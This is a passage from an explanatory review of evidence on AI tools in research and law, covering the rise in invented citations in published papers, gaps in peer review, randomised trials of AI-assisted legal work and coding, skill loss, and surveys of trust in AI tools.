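The team counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find it in any of four databases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the method's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the "fabricated" references may be real. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the method missed.

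*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) relied more on manual checking in its study of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it could not match to a database, and the researchers then searched for the missing works themselves. They found invented references in only 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged.

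Two other counts involve companies with a commercial interest in the problem. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the same 100 references, so it is not an independent check of GPTZero's count. *Nature* and Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking tools, confirmed invalid references in 65 of just over 4,000 publications sampled from five large publishers, according to The Slop's *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist*.

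| Papers | Who counted | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2023 | Topaz's team | 0.04% |
| PubMed Central, 2025 | Topaz's team | 0.22% |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | Topaz's team | 0.36% |
| Three language-technology conferences, 2024 | Sakai and colleagues | 0.28% |
| Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | GPTZero | 1.1% |
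| Five large publishers, 2025 | *Nature* and Grounded AI | about 1.6% |

Sakai and colleagues found a higher rate at neighbouring conferences than GPTZero did at NeurIPS, which makes the company's figure plausible. Wherever the same method was used for more than one year, the share rises steeply. The pattern also appears in smaller fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), another hand-checked count, found three invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

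It is harder to say which level is right. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) or a PubMed number. That left out more than a fifth of all references, and invented ones may be especially common among them.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total number of hallucinated references without judging each one individually. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the titles of 111 million references from four archives, including PubMed Central, against databases. Some real titles always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they treated the failure rate before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as hallucination. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated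 references in 2025 by projecting trends from August to the end of the year.

In each archive, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 percentage points or more. The rise in PubMed Central was roughly nine times the level that Topaz's team found in 2025. Zhao's method can detect invented references that have no identifier, but it could also count growth in other hard-to-find sources as hallucination. The true share for biomedical papers may well lie between the two estimates.

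Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers his team identified had only one or two made-up references, and that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked an AI tool's output. Zhao and colleagues likewise found made-up references spread thinly over many papers. The problem was worse in papers by small teams and in those with more signs of AI-assisted writing. On the preprint server arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on similar unaffected papers. Newcomers know fewer of the real papers in their field, so a made-up title is less likely to strike them as odd.

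Language models are the most likely main cause of the increase, given its timing and its link to AI-assisted writing, but this evidence doesn't prove that a model invented any particular reference. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, may have produced some of the non-existent references. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can also copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

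An invented reference is strong evidence that the authors did not read the source, but its effect on the findings depends on what it supports. A single invented reference in an introduction may not affect them at all. One paper in the *Lancet* audit, however, had 18 apparent fabrications among its 30 references, which leaves little reason to trust its account of the field. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

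### What peer review misses

Peer reviewers rarely remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Moderators at arXiv reject a disproportionate number of papers with invented references, but nearly 79% of invented references still get through.

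Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026. Many publishers probably learned of the errors only from the audit. The lack of action suggests that readers had not spotted most of the errors or had not reported them.

Reviewers can understandably miss an invented reference, because they are judging whether the research is sound and papers cite many works (a median of 39 in Sakai's sample). Software could check the references, but current tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct references, so a reviewer using it would still have to look up about half of the correct ones by hand.

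Some reviewers now use AI to write their reviews. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford used changes in vocabulary to estimate how common this was. Models use certain adjectives, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", far more often than human reviewers do. Suppose such a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 21% of model-written ones. If it now appears in 3% of all sentences, models wrote (3 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 10%, of them.

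Liang and colleagues used the frequencies of many words together to estimate that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. They found no clear increase in such text in reviews for the *Nature* group of journals. The method estimates a total without identifying individual reviews, so nobody has to accuse a particular reviewer. It also can't show whether reviewers read the paper and used a model to improve their wording, or let the model judge the paper.

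Pangram, which sells detection software, later classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated. This is higher than Liang's estimate, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because Pangram counted whole reviews and Liang estimated a share of text. Neither result shows whether AI-written reviews let more errors through. A model with access to a search tool might check references that a human reviewer would skip.

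### Would a court have caught the error sooner?

In the *Flycatcher* case, the court awarded nearly $39,000 to the attorney who exposed the invented citations. A reader who finds an invented reference in a journal article usually gets nothing. Researchers may also keep using the article for years, whereas a brief matters mainly until the judge rules.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, expect invented material to be more common in legal filings than in papers, harder to detect and less likely to be corrected, because science has better indexes and several layers of editorial review. They are probably right about many documents without a structured list of sources, such as policy memos. Their argument is weaker for American case law, since lawyers can look up a citation in a commercial database or a free archive about as easily as scientists can look up a paper.

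Scientists are able to catch invented references, but an opponent in a lawsuit has more reason to look for them. Errors should therefore last longer in papers than in contested lawsuits, though a self-represented opponent may not know how to look for invented cases. The available figures can't show whether this is true, because there is no comparable figure for court filings to set against Zhao's 85.3% survival rate.

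An invented reference can also become harder to detect over time. When several papers cite the same non-existent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it. An author who searches for the title then finds an entry that seems to confirm the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Courts face a similar risk when a judge's order repeats an invented case.

### Do scientists produce more and understand less?

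In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less" (quoted in HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*). Their concern applies even when the AI's output is correct.

Messeri and Crockett described four roles that scientists imagine for AI:

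- The *Oracle* searches and summarises a literature too large for anyone to read.
- The *Surrogate* generates data, for example by answering survey questions in place of people.
- The *Quant* analyses datasets too big or complex for a human.
- The *Arbiter* judges papers and helps decide what to publish.

Each role appeals to scientists partly because it seems to overcome a human limit, such as lack of time or personal bias. Messeri and Crockett argued that this appeal can lead to three illusions. A scientist may believe she understands something better than she does because the tool handles it well. She may think she is exploring every possible hypothesis when she is exploring only those that suit the tool. And she may think the tool has no point of view, although its training data and design reflect particular people's choices.

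The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Baumann's results show that changing the model or prompt can reverse a finding, which undermines the idea that AI labels are objective. Hao's results show that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. This is consistent with the illusion about hypotheses, but it doesn't show what scientists believe about the range of their own work. The closest evidence for the illusion of understanding is Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment with members of the public, in which an AI assistant raised confidence much more than accuracy.

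Other critics put more blame on academic incentives. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that pressure to publish rewards speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour. This fits Zhao's data, in which authors who cited hallucinated references on arXiv had published much less than their peers before 2023 but had largely caught up by 2025. *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI* (Trotta, 2025) argues that scientists should restrain their use of AI so that research keeps advancing knowledge for humans.

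More optimistic researchers see AI as an aid to human judgement. *AI in Science*, an economics working paper, models AI as a tool for searching large numbers of possible combinations, such as candidate molecules or designs, and concludes that this makes science more productive. The paper treats human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse or the context is subtle. This only partly answers critics such as Messeri and Crockett, who worry that reliance on AI will weaken that judgement.

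Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of research. A biologist who wants a protein's structure to design an experiment can benefit from AlphaFold without knowing how it reached its prediction. Someone who wants to know why proteins fold as they do may gain much less from the same output. The extra work on little-studied proteins is a clear benefit if the purpose of research is to produce useful results, but if the purpose is to explain nature, the work counts as progress only if scientists come to understand those proteins better.

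An experiment could test the claim about understanding. Scientists would analyse a dataset in their own field, and a randomly chosen half would have access to an AI tool. They would then rate how well they understood the result, before explaining it and predicting what would happen if one condition changed. Messeri and Crockett's argument implies that the AI group would overrate its understanding by more than the other group, even when its analysis was right.

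## Do the tools improve the work, and can users tell?

Relying on a tool that is sometimes wrong can still be sensible if it makes the work better or quicker. Randomised trials test this by giving a tool to some people and not to others. Three such trials have measured legal work. All three tested law students rather than practising lawyers, and they are not fully independent because Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota co-authored each one.

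### GPT-4 saved time but barely raised grades

For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 Minnesota students four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. After several hours of training, each student did some tasks with GPT-4 and others without it. The researchers timed the work and graded it without knowing whether the student had used AI.

| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
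|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

Even the largest gain in quality was smaller than the difference between a B+ and an A−. Where GPT-4 improved the work, weaker students benefited most, but the time savings were about the same for slow and fast workers.

The students judged the tool's effects fairly well. Before they knew their grades, they said it had improved their speed more than the quality of their work, and they correctly identified the tasks where it had improved quality most. This suggests that they could tell which tasks GPT-4 helped with, but not that they could spot its errors within a task, such as a bad clause in a contract.

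Choi and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what AI can do for legal efficiency, because specialised tools were arriving, models were improving and lawyers would get more practice than the students had. But the gains could also be smaller for lawyers, because the students weren't going to file anything and so had less reason to spend time opening every source.

### Newer tools improved the work itself

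A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared three groups of upper-level students on six tasks. One group used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before answering. Another used Vincent AI, a retrieval-augmented legal tool, and the third had no AI. Accounts differ on whether 127 or 137 students took part.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 mostly had not. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, with some of the strongest results in drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

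These percentages look much larger than the time savings in the first trial partly because they are on a different scale. If productivity means quality divided by time, someone who does equally good work in a third less time is 50% more productive. On that scale, ignoring the small changes in grades, the GPT-4 time savings equal productivity gains of 13% to 47%. The newer tools still did better, but by less than comparing 130% with 32% suggests. The tasks also differed between the trials.

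Productivity figures can also leave out the errors that matter most in court. Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but introduced some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. A reader who judged memos by their depth would therefore have favored the riskier tool's work. Both tools date from 2024, so the finding is better evidence that high-quality analysis can be unreliable than a guide to which product to buy now.

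### When the AI is taken away

The third trial tested whether people understand legal material less well after letting AI digest it. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz released it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year students worked on an obscure subject, restrictions that stay attached to a piece of personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the trial's stages.

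| Stage | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to new facts, with one's own summary to hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the resulting memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

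The early-AI group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, and those students finished faster, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. (Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a gain of nearly 60% in "overall performance", which probably describes the summaries too.)

The researchers had registered a prediction that these students would struggle once they lost the tool, and they designed the trial to test it. Instead, the students wrote better memos in the third stage, when nobody had AI, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

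In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the mechanism behind the advantage in the third stage was clear. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the summary, so he concluded that AI had helped students understand the rules and that they carried this understanding forward.

But students had their own summaries in front of them as they wrote the memo, so those with better summaries could write better memos without understanding the law any better. The statistical control can't separate this explanation from better understanding. The multiple-choice questions test understanding more cleanly because students answered them without notes. Early AI use did no detectable harm on these questions, which is reassuring but weaker than evidence of a gain, and six questions measure understanding only roughly.

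Students had also received instructions on using the tool well. They uploaded the sources, asked Gemini for a rule, checked its answer against the sources and asked follow-up questions. In a reply to critics on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), the researchers conceded that this was "quite artificial", since a partner doesn't usually supply the sources or explain how to use AI. They said this setup might be one reason the benefit lasted. Schwarcz also accepts that a different design might have produced the harm he expected.

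### Revising a good draft with AI

In the last stage, students who had written weak memos often improved them with Gemini, but some strong memos got worse. Schwarcz speculated that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to the tool, which blurred precise wording and added repetition. The paper advises lawyers not to use AI when they are exhausted or short of time.

Regression to the mean could account for some of the decline. Any grade is partly luck, so the students with the best memos include some whom the grader marked generously. Their next grade will tend to be lower even if their work is just as good, and the weakest students' next grade will tend to be higher. This would make the scores more alike, as the researchers found. Measuring how much of the change came from the tool would require a comparison group that revised without AI, which this trial didn't have.

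The practical advice is sensible either way, because a lawyer who has weighed every word has more to lose from a rewrite than one with a rough draft. She can also ask for a list of suggested changes instead of a new version, and accept them one by one.

### Developers who felt faster

Law students seemed to know roughly where GPT-4 had helped them. Experienced programmers were much worse at judging whether AI had helped them in a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

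The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

METR's later data do not support the slowdown. In a follow-up experiment described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. METR warned that many developers had left tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the experiment. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain may be larger.

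The 2025 trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is saving them time, even just after using it, though it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. Programmers may misjudge the time partly because waiting for a model and reading its output feels easier than writing code, but the trial did not test that.

### What scientists report about their own speed

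None of these studies is a comparable trial of working scientists, and the largest recent source on how they use a chat assistant comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. In November 2026 it published an analysis of more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. It also surveyed 251 scientists. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that those surveyed believed they did research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT. They estimated that without it, programming would take almost three times as long and generating ideas twice as long.

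The developers in METR's study got this kind of estimate wrong. Their tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If the scientists were equally mistaken, a task they think takes half the usual time would really take about three-quarters of it, so they would save about half as much time as they thought. This calculation is rough, since nobody knows whether scientists misjudge their speed by the same amount or in the same direction.

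The sample probably favours enthusiasts, because the messages came from a free plan, launched in July, for which scientists had to apply. OpenAI offers the plan to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Scientists who had found ChatGPT useless had little reason to apply. OpenAI also benefits if scientists find its product valuable, and the report had not been peer reviewed.

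The count of messages by task has a different weakness, which is that no person checked the labels. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that an automated tool sorted the messages so that OpenAI's staff did not have to read private conversations. Based on the tool's labels, more than half of the average user's messages concerned reading and writing, over two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT for ideas, and more than a quarter used it to assess manuscripts.

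About 45% of those surveyed said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers, which limited its usefulness. The other 55% could be more worrying, depending on why they didn't report this. Some may have found checking quick enough not to mention. Others may not have checked at all, in which case they wouldn't have reported the problem even if the answers were wrong.

A survey can capture what people do more accurately by asking about a particular occasion. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analyses 527 written accounts in which scientists who program described one recent use of AI and rated their confidence. People who had given up on AI answered different questions, so the accounts again come from people who found AI worth using.

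### Time saved in drafting can go on checking

Checking a tool's output can take up all the time the tool saved in drafting, a problem legal writers call the verification-value paradox. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that having to verify every response thoroughly largely defeats the purpose of using a language model in legal practice.

Suppose a lawyer takes 300 minutes to research and write a memo that cites 20 cases. With AI, she spends 30 minutes writing prompts and reading the draft. The table shows what happens as she checks more thoroughly. The minutes are invented for illustration.

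| Minutes spent on | Confirming that each case exists | Also reading each case for the cited point | Also searching for missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and first reading | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Checking 20 citations | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Fixing errors | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Searching for omissions | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 110 | 280 | 370 |
| Saved, compared with 300 | 190 | 20 | −70 |

If she does only the quickest check, she saves over three hours but catches only invented cases. If she reads every case, she loses nearly all of that time. If she also searches for authority that the draft left out, she would have been better off writing the memo herself.

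In the GPT-4 trial, students saved so little time on the client memo that extra checking could cancel the gain. They wrote it 11.8% faster, which would save about 35 minutes on a five-hour memo. Looking up 12 more cases at three minutes each would take about as long.

*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a co-author of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, describes the same problem in legal practice. It says that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than producing the work directly, or has led to worse results, and that this was particularly likely with highly skilled lawyers or work that needed precision. The author thinks newer evidence increasingly favours AI.

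The paradox fails when checking is much easier than producing the work. In the table's middle column, the lawyer breaks even when each case takes 11 minutes to read. If she already knows half the cases and can confirm those in two minutes each, checking takes 120 minutes instead of 200, and she saves 100 minutes overall. Expertise doesn't always make the tool faster to use than working without it, because an expert also writes faster unaided. The gap between checking and producing can be wider in programming, where one set of automated tests may check a long piece of code in seconds, if the tests cover what matters.

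The need to check an AI tool's answer does not always cancel out the benefit of using it. Students who used Gemini to summarise five sources were told to check its answer against them, yet they finished sooner and wrote better summaries. How thoroughly they checked is unclear, and five supplied sources are much easier to check than an open-ended search of American case law.

Low stakes are another exception, since not every answer needs a full check. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong and *v* the minutes needed to check it. With *E* again as the loss from an error that gets through, here in minutes, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *E* is greater than *v*. (This assumes that the check always finds the error.) For a ten-minute check:

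- With a 5% chance of error, checking pays if a missed error costs more than 200 minutes.
- With a 0.5% chance, it pays only if a missed error costs more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

To apply this rule, the lawyer has to know *p* for her tool and task, and she usually doesn't. Williams points out that the American Bar Association's ethics guidance allows less review when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, but he argues that the legal system lacks the evidence to apply this guidance. Without that evidence, the lawyer either checks everything and loses the time the tool saved, or accepts a risk she can't estimate.

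### Losing a skill, or never learning it

A tool that helps people do a job could make them worse at it later. The best-known evidence comes from Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flags precancerous growths called adenomas during the examination. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that in the three months before the change, the specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

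If adenomas were equally common among the patients in both periods, the doctors were missing about one in five of the cases they would previously have found. But the study, published in 2025, was not a randomised trial. Doctors had the AI on some days and not on others, and the patients they examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is also a short time for a specialist to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, so the doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the tool. That would matter just as much to the patient but might be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, said more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

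Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested how AI assistance affects learning rather than the loss of existing skills. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task with web search and written instructions, and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result. However, the sample is small and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

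The engineers' quiz scores seem to conflict with the law trial, in which early AI use did no detectable harm to comprehension. A likely reason is that the tasks differed. The law students had to explain a rule and were told to question the tool's explanation and compare it with the sources. The engineers had to produce working code, which a person can do with an assistant without learning how the code works. If so, the effect on comprehension depends on whether the user still has to do the thinking that the later test requires. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, neither of which varied the instructions to test it.

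Neither trial followed people for long. Schwarcz's law students worked for about three hours. He regards the effect on long-term skill as the biggest risk and says there are still no data on it. He is cautious about letting first-year students use AI before they have learned to read and reason unaided. Research published in 2018 by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, suggests what could happen over a career. He studied accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

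Skill loss of this kind would also make overreliance worse, because users need skill to catch a tool's mistakes. The engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on quiz questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to review an assistant's work. A better tool might not make up for this. If its error rate fell from 10% to 5% while its users went from catching 80% of errors to catching 50%, undetected errors would rise from 2 to 2.5 per hundred answers.

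## Why does confidence in the tools rise and fall?

Few people who use an AI tool at work measure how often it is right. They form an impression from the errors they learn of, the vendor's promises and what they read, and that impression can change a lot while the tool's accuracy stays the same. The Thomson Reuters Institute describes this using the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which early excitement about a technology gives way to a "trough of disillusionment" before expectations settle. The institute places the peak of excitement about generative AI in late 2023 and 2024. Experiments support some of the mechanisms that could cause such a swing, but the survey evidence that lawyers and scientists have been through one is much weaker.

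### What a visible error does to trust

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named people's reluctance to use a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications, and could bet a bonus on either a model or a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make forecasting errors were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors among the causes of underreliance and note that people can give undue weight to memorable experiences.

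One error can lower trust in a tool more than many right answers raise it, and some of that asymmetry is correct arithmetic. Suppose a tool has given 19 right answers out of 20, and a lawyer is 95% confident in it. If the next answer is wrong, its record falls to 19 out of 21, or about 90%, and it needs 19 right answers in a row to return to 95%. She is biased only if she counts the error as more than one error. If she counts it as three, the tool needs 57 right answers. Dietvorst and his colleagues did find a bias, because their participants gave up the model for a forecaster with a worse record.

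Later studies qualified this finding. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Lawyers can rewrite every line of an AI draft, so they may be more forgiving of its errors than people who have to accept a forecast unchanged. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The earlier and later findings may be compatible, since Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail.

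People don't always stop relying on a chat assistant after seeing it make errors. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, participants who had a bonus and immediate feedback still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Seven puzzles may be too few for distrust to build up.

Users' trust also depends only on the errors they notice. Suppose an old tool makes ten errors per hundred answers, of which six are invented cases and four are misreadings of real ones. Its replacement also makes ten, but only one is an invented case and nine are misreadings. A lawyer who checks that every case exists, but doesn't read any of them, would see the error rate fall from 6% to 1% and trust the new tool more, although it is no more accurate.

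### One opinion for many tasks

As an earlier example showed, a lawyer can trust a tool too much on hard requests if it gets 2% of easy requests wrong but 30% of hard ones. The same error rates can also lead her to trust it too little. If she makes 90 easy requests and ten hard ones, the tool gets about three of the hard ones wrong. If she catches those three errors and stops using the tool, she also gives up about 88 correct answers to easy requests.

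The bad reputation of chat assistants may have spread to AI models that work quite differently. *Why experts don't trust AI, even as nearly everyone uses it* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Mike Connell of Enthought, a company that builds AI systems for research. Connell describes laboratory scientists who refused to use models that a computational scientist at their own company had developed for them. He also says that when he asks research leaders what they are doing with AI, they almost always think of language models. But the scientists may have had good reasons to refuse, because Connell also says that standard simulation software often leaves out physics that specialists know. His account of the refusal is a single anecdote, and his company sells a solution to the problem he describes.

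Many users distinguish between tasks when asked. In the Sapio Sciences survey, more than half of the laboratory scientists called public AI tools useful for some tasks but not others, and 15% called them poorly suited to scientific work. But users may not act on these opinions. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* describes a survey of software developers by Sonar, which sells code-review software. Only 55% thought AI tools were effective for helping to write new code, but 90% used them for it, more than for any other task. Developers did use AI less where errors would be more serious. Some 88% used it for prototypes, compared with 58% for internal software critical to the business.

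### Promises come early and tests come late

Vendors shape users' expectations before the tools have been independently tested, as legal publishers did with their claims about hallucination. In the foreword to Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, chief executive Steve Hasker writes that "The AI tools are ready" and that organisations have not yet transformed themselves to match.

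Customers have little data of their own to check such claims. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 18% of respondents said their organisation measured its return on AI, and another 40% didn't know whether it did. Yet Thomson Reuters' *How AI Is Transforming the Legal* reports that 53% of respondents said their organisations were already seeing a return. The two figures come from different surveys, but if both held for the same group, at least 35% would be reporting a return without knowing of any measurement.

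In the institute's 2025 survey, 29% of respondents expected generative AI to become central to their workflow within a year. By the next survey, the share who said it was central had risen by only three percentage points.

Published tests correct expectations about AI tools, but often after the model has changed. In 2026, business readers were still encountering Randazzo and Kellogg's study of consultants arguing with GPT-4, a 2023 model. Surveys have a similar delay. Wiley published its first survey of researchers in February 2025, using answers from April and August 2024.

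Out-of-date evidence can make users too doubtful or too confident. A lawyer who gave up on ChatGPT because GPT-3.5 invented cases would be too pessimistic about later models. But in Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 invented citations more than five times as often as the best GPT-4o release. A user who had grown confident with the older model and didn't notice the change would have faced the higher rate under the same product name.

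### What repeated surveys show

Researchers would have to ask comparable people the same question at least three times to detect a swing in confidence, since two surveys can show only a rise or a fall. Few existing surveys come close to meeting this requirement. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* compares Wiley's first two surveys. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The Thomson Reuters Institute surveys lawyers along with tax, risk and government professionals.

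| Who answered | Share using AI | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (Wiley, 2024 to 2025) | 57% to 84% | Worried about inaccuracy and hallucination: 51% to 64% |
| Developers (Stack Overflow, 2024 to 2025) | 76% to 84%, including those planning to | Distrust the accuracy of the output: 31% to 46% |
| Professionals (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2025 to 2026) | 22% to 40% of organisations | Think generative AI should be applied to their work: 62% to 66% |

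Use rose in all three groups, while doubt about accuracy rose among researchers and developers. In 2024 Wiley's respondents believed that AI already outperformed humans in over half of the uses listed, but a year later they believed this of only 30% of uses. This drop may exaggerate the change in opinion. If Wiley counted a use when most respondents thought AI was better at it, a small shift from just above half to just below would remove that use from the count.

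Researchers surveyed by Wiley still found AI tools useful after their expectations fell. In 2025, 85% said AI had made them more efficient, and nearly three-quarters said it had improved both the quantity and the quality of their work. Wiley describes the drop in expectations as a "reality check", and these researchers may well have become better calibrated. The survey can't confirm this, because it didn't compare respondents' opinions with the accuracy of the tools they used.

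The researchers' doubts may also concern a narrow set of products. In Wiley's 2025 survey, 80% used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and 25% used AI research assistants. On average, only 11% had heard of each specialised tool. Most used a free tool, including some who had access to a paid one. *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025) reports that the first sample was nearly 5,000 people, about twice the size of the 2025 sample. With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation for a 13-point rise in concern, but the two groups may still not be comparable.

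Among developers, trust fell while distrust rose. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that 43% trusted the accuracy of AI output in 2024 and 33% in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives 40% and 29% for the same survey, so the level is uncertain, but the fall is about the same size. Over 70% had a favourable view of AI tools in both 2023 and 2024, compared with 60% in 2025. These are only three readings, but they show a plateau followed by a drop, with no earlier rise.

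The share of legal and other professionals who thought generative AI should be applied to their work rose from 54% in 2024 to 62% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. This isn't a direct measure of confidence, because someone can hold that view without trusting the output. The figures show no dip, though they start in 2024 and could miss a peak in 2023. More respondents in 2026 than in 2025 saw AI as a threat to jobs, billing and the need for professionals, but that is a worry about the effects of capable tools rather than unreliable ones.

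A much larger survey of the general public found that people trusted AI less and worried about it more than in a survey of 17 countries before ChatGPT's release. Buntz reports that researchers from KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries in 2025. Two-thirds used AI regularly, and 46% were willing to trust it.

None of these surveys shows that people relied on AI less. In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before adding it to a project. Full trust is a high standard, so the 96% is no surprise, but the low rate of review is more worrying. Effort may be one reason, since 38% said AI-generated code took more work to review than their colleagues' code.

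Many users trust AI tools only conditionally. Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, reports on 347 American engineers and engineering students who used AI. Of these, 88.8% trusted its results only with verification, and 5.8% trusted them without hesitation. About half said they usually checked the results with a rough hand calculation.

### Changing samples and changing tools

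The survey results could have changed even if nobody's trust in a given tool had changed. For example, newcomers may be more sceptical than the enthusiasts who adopted AI first. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) gives some support for this. Lack of trust was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users.

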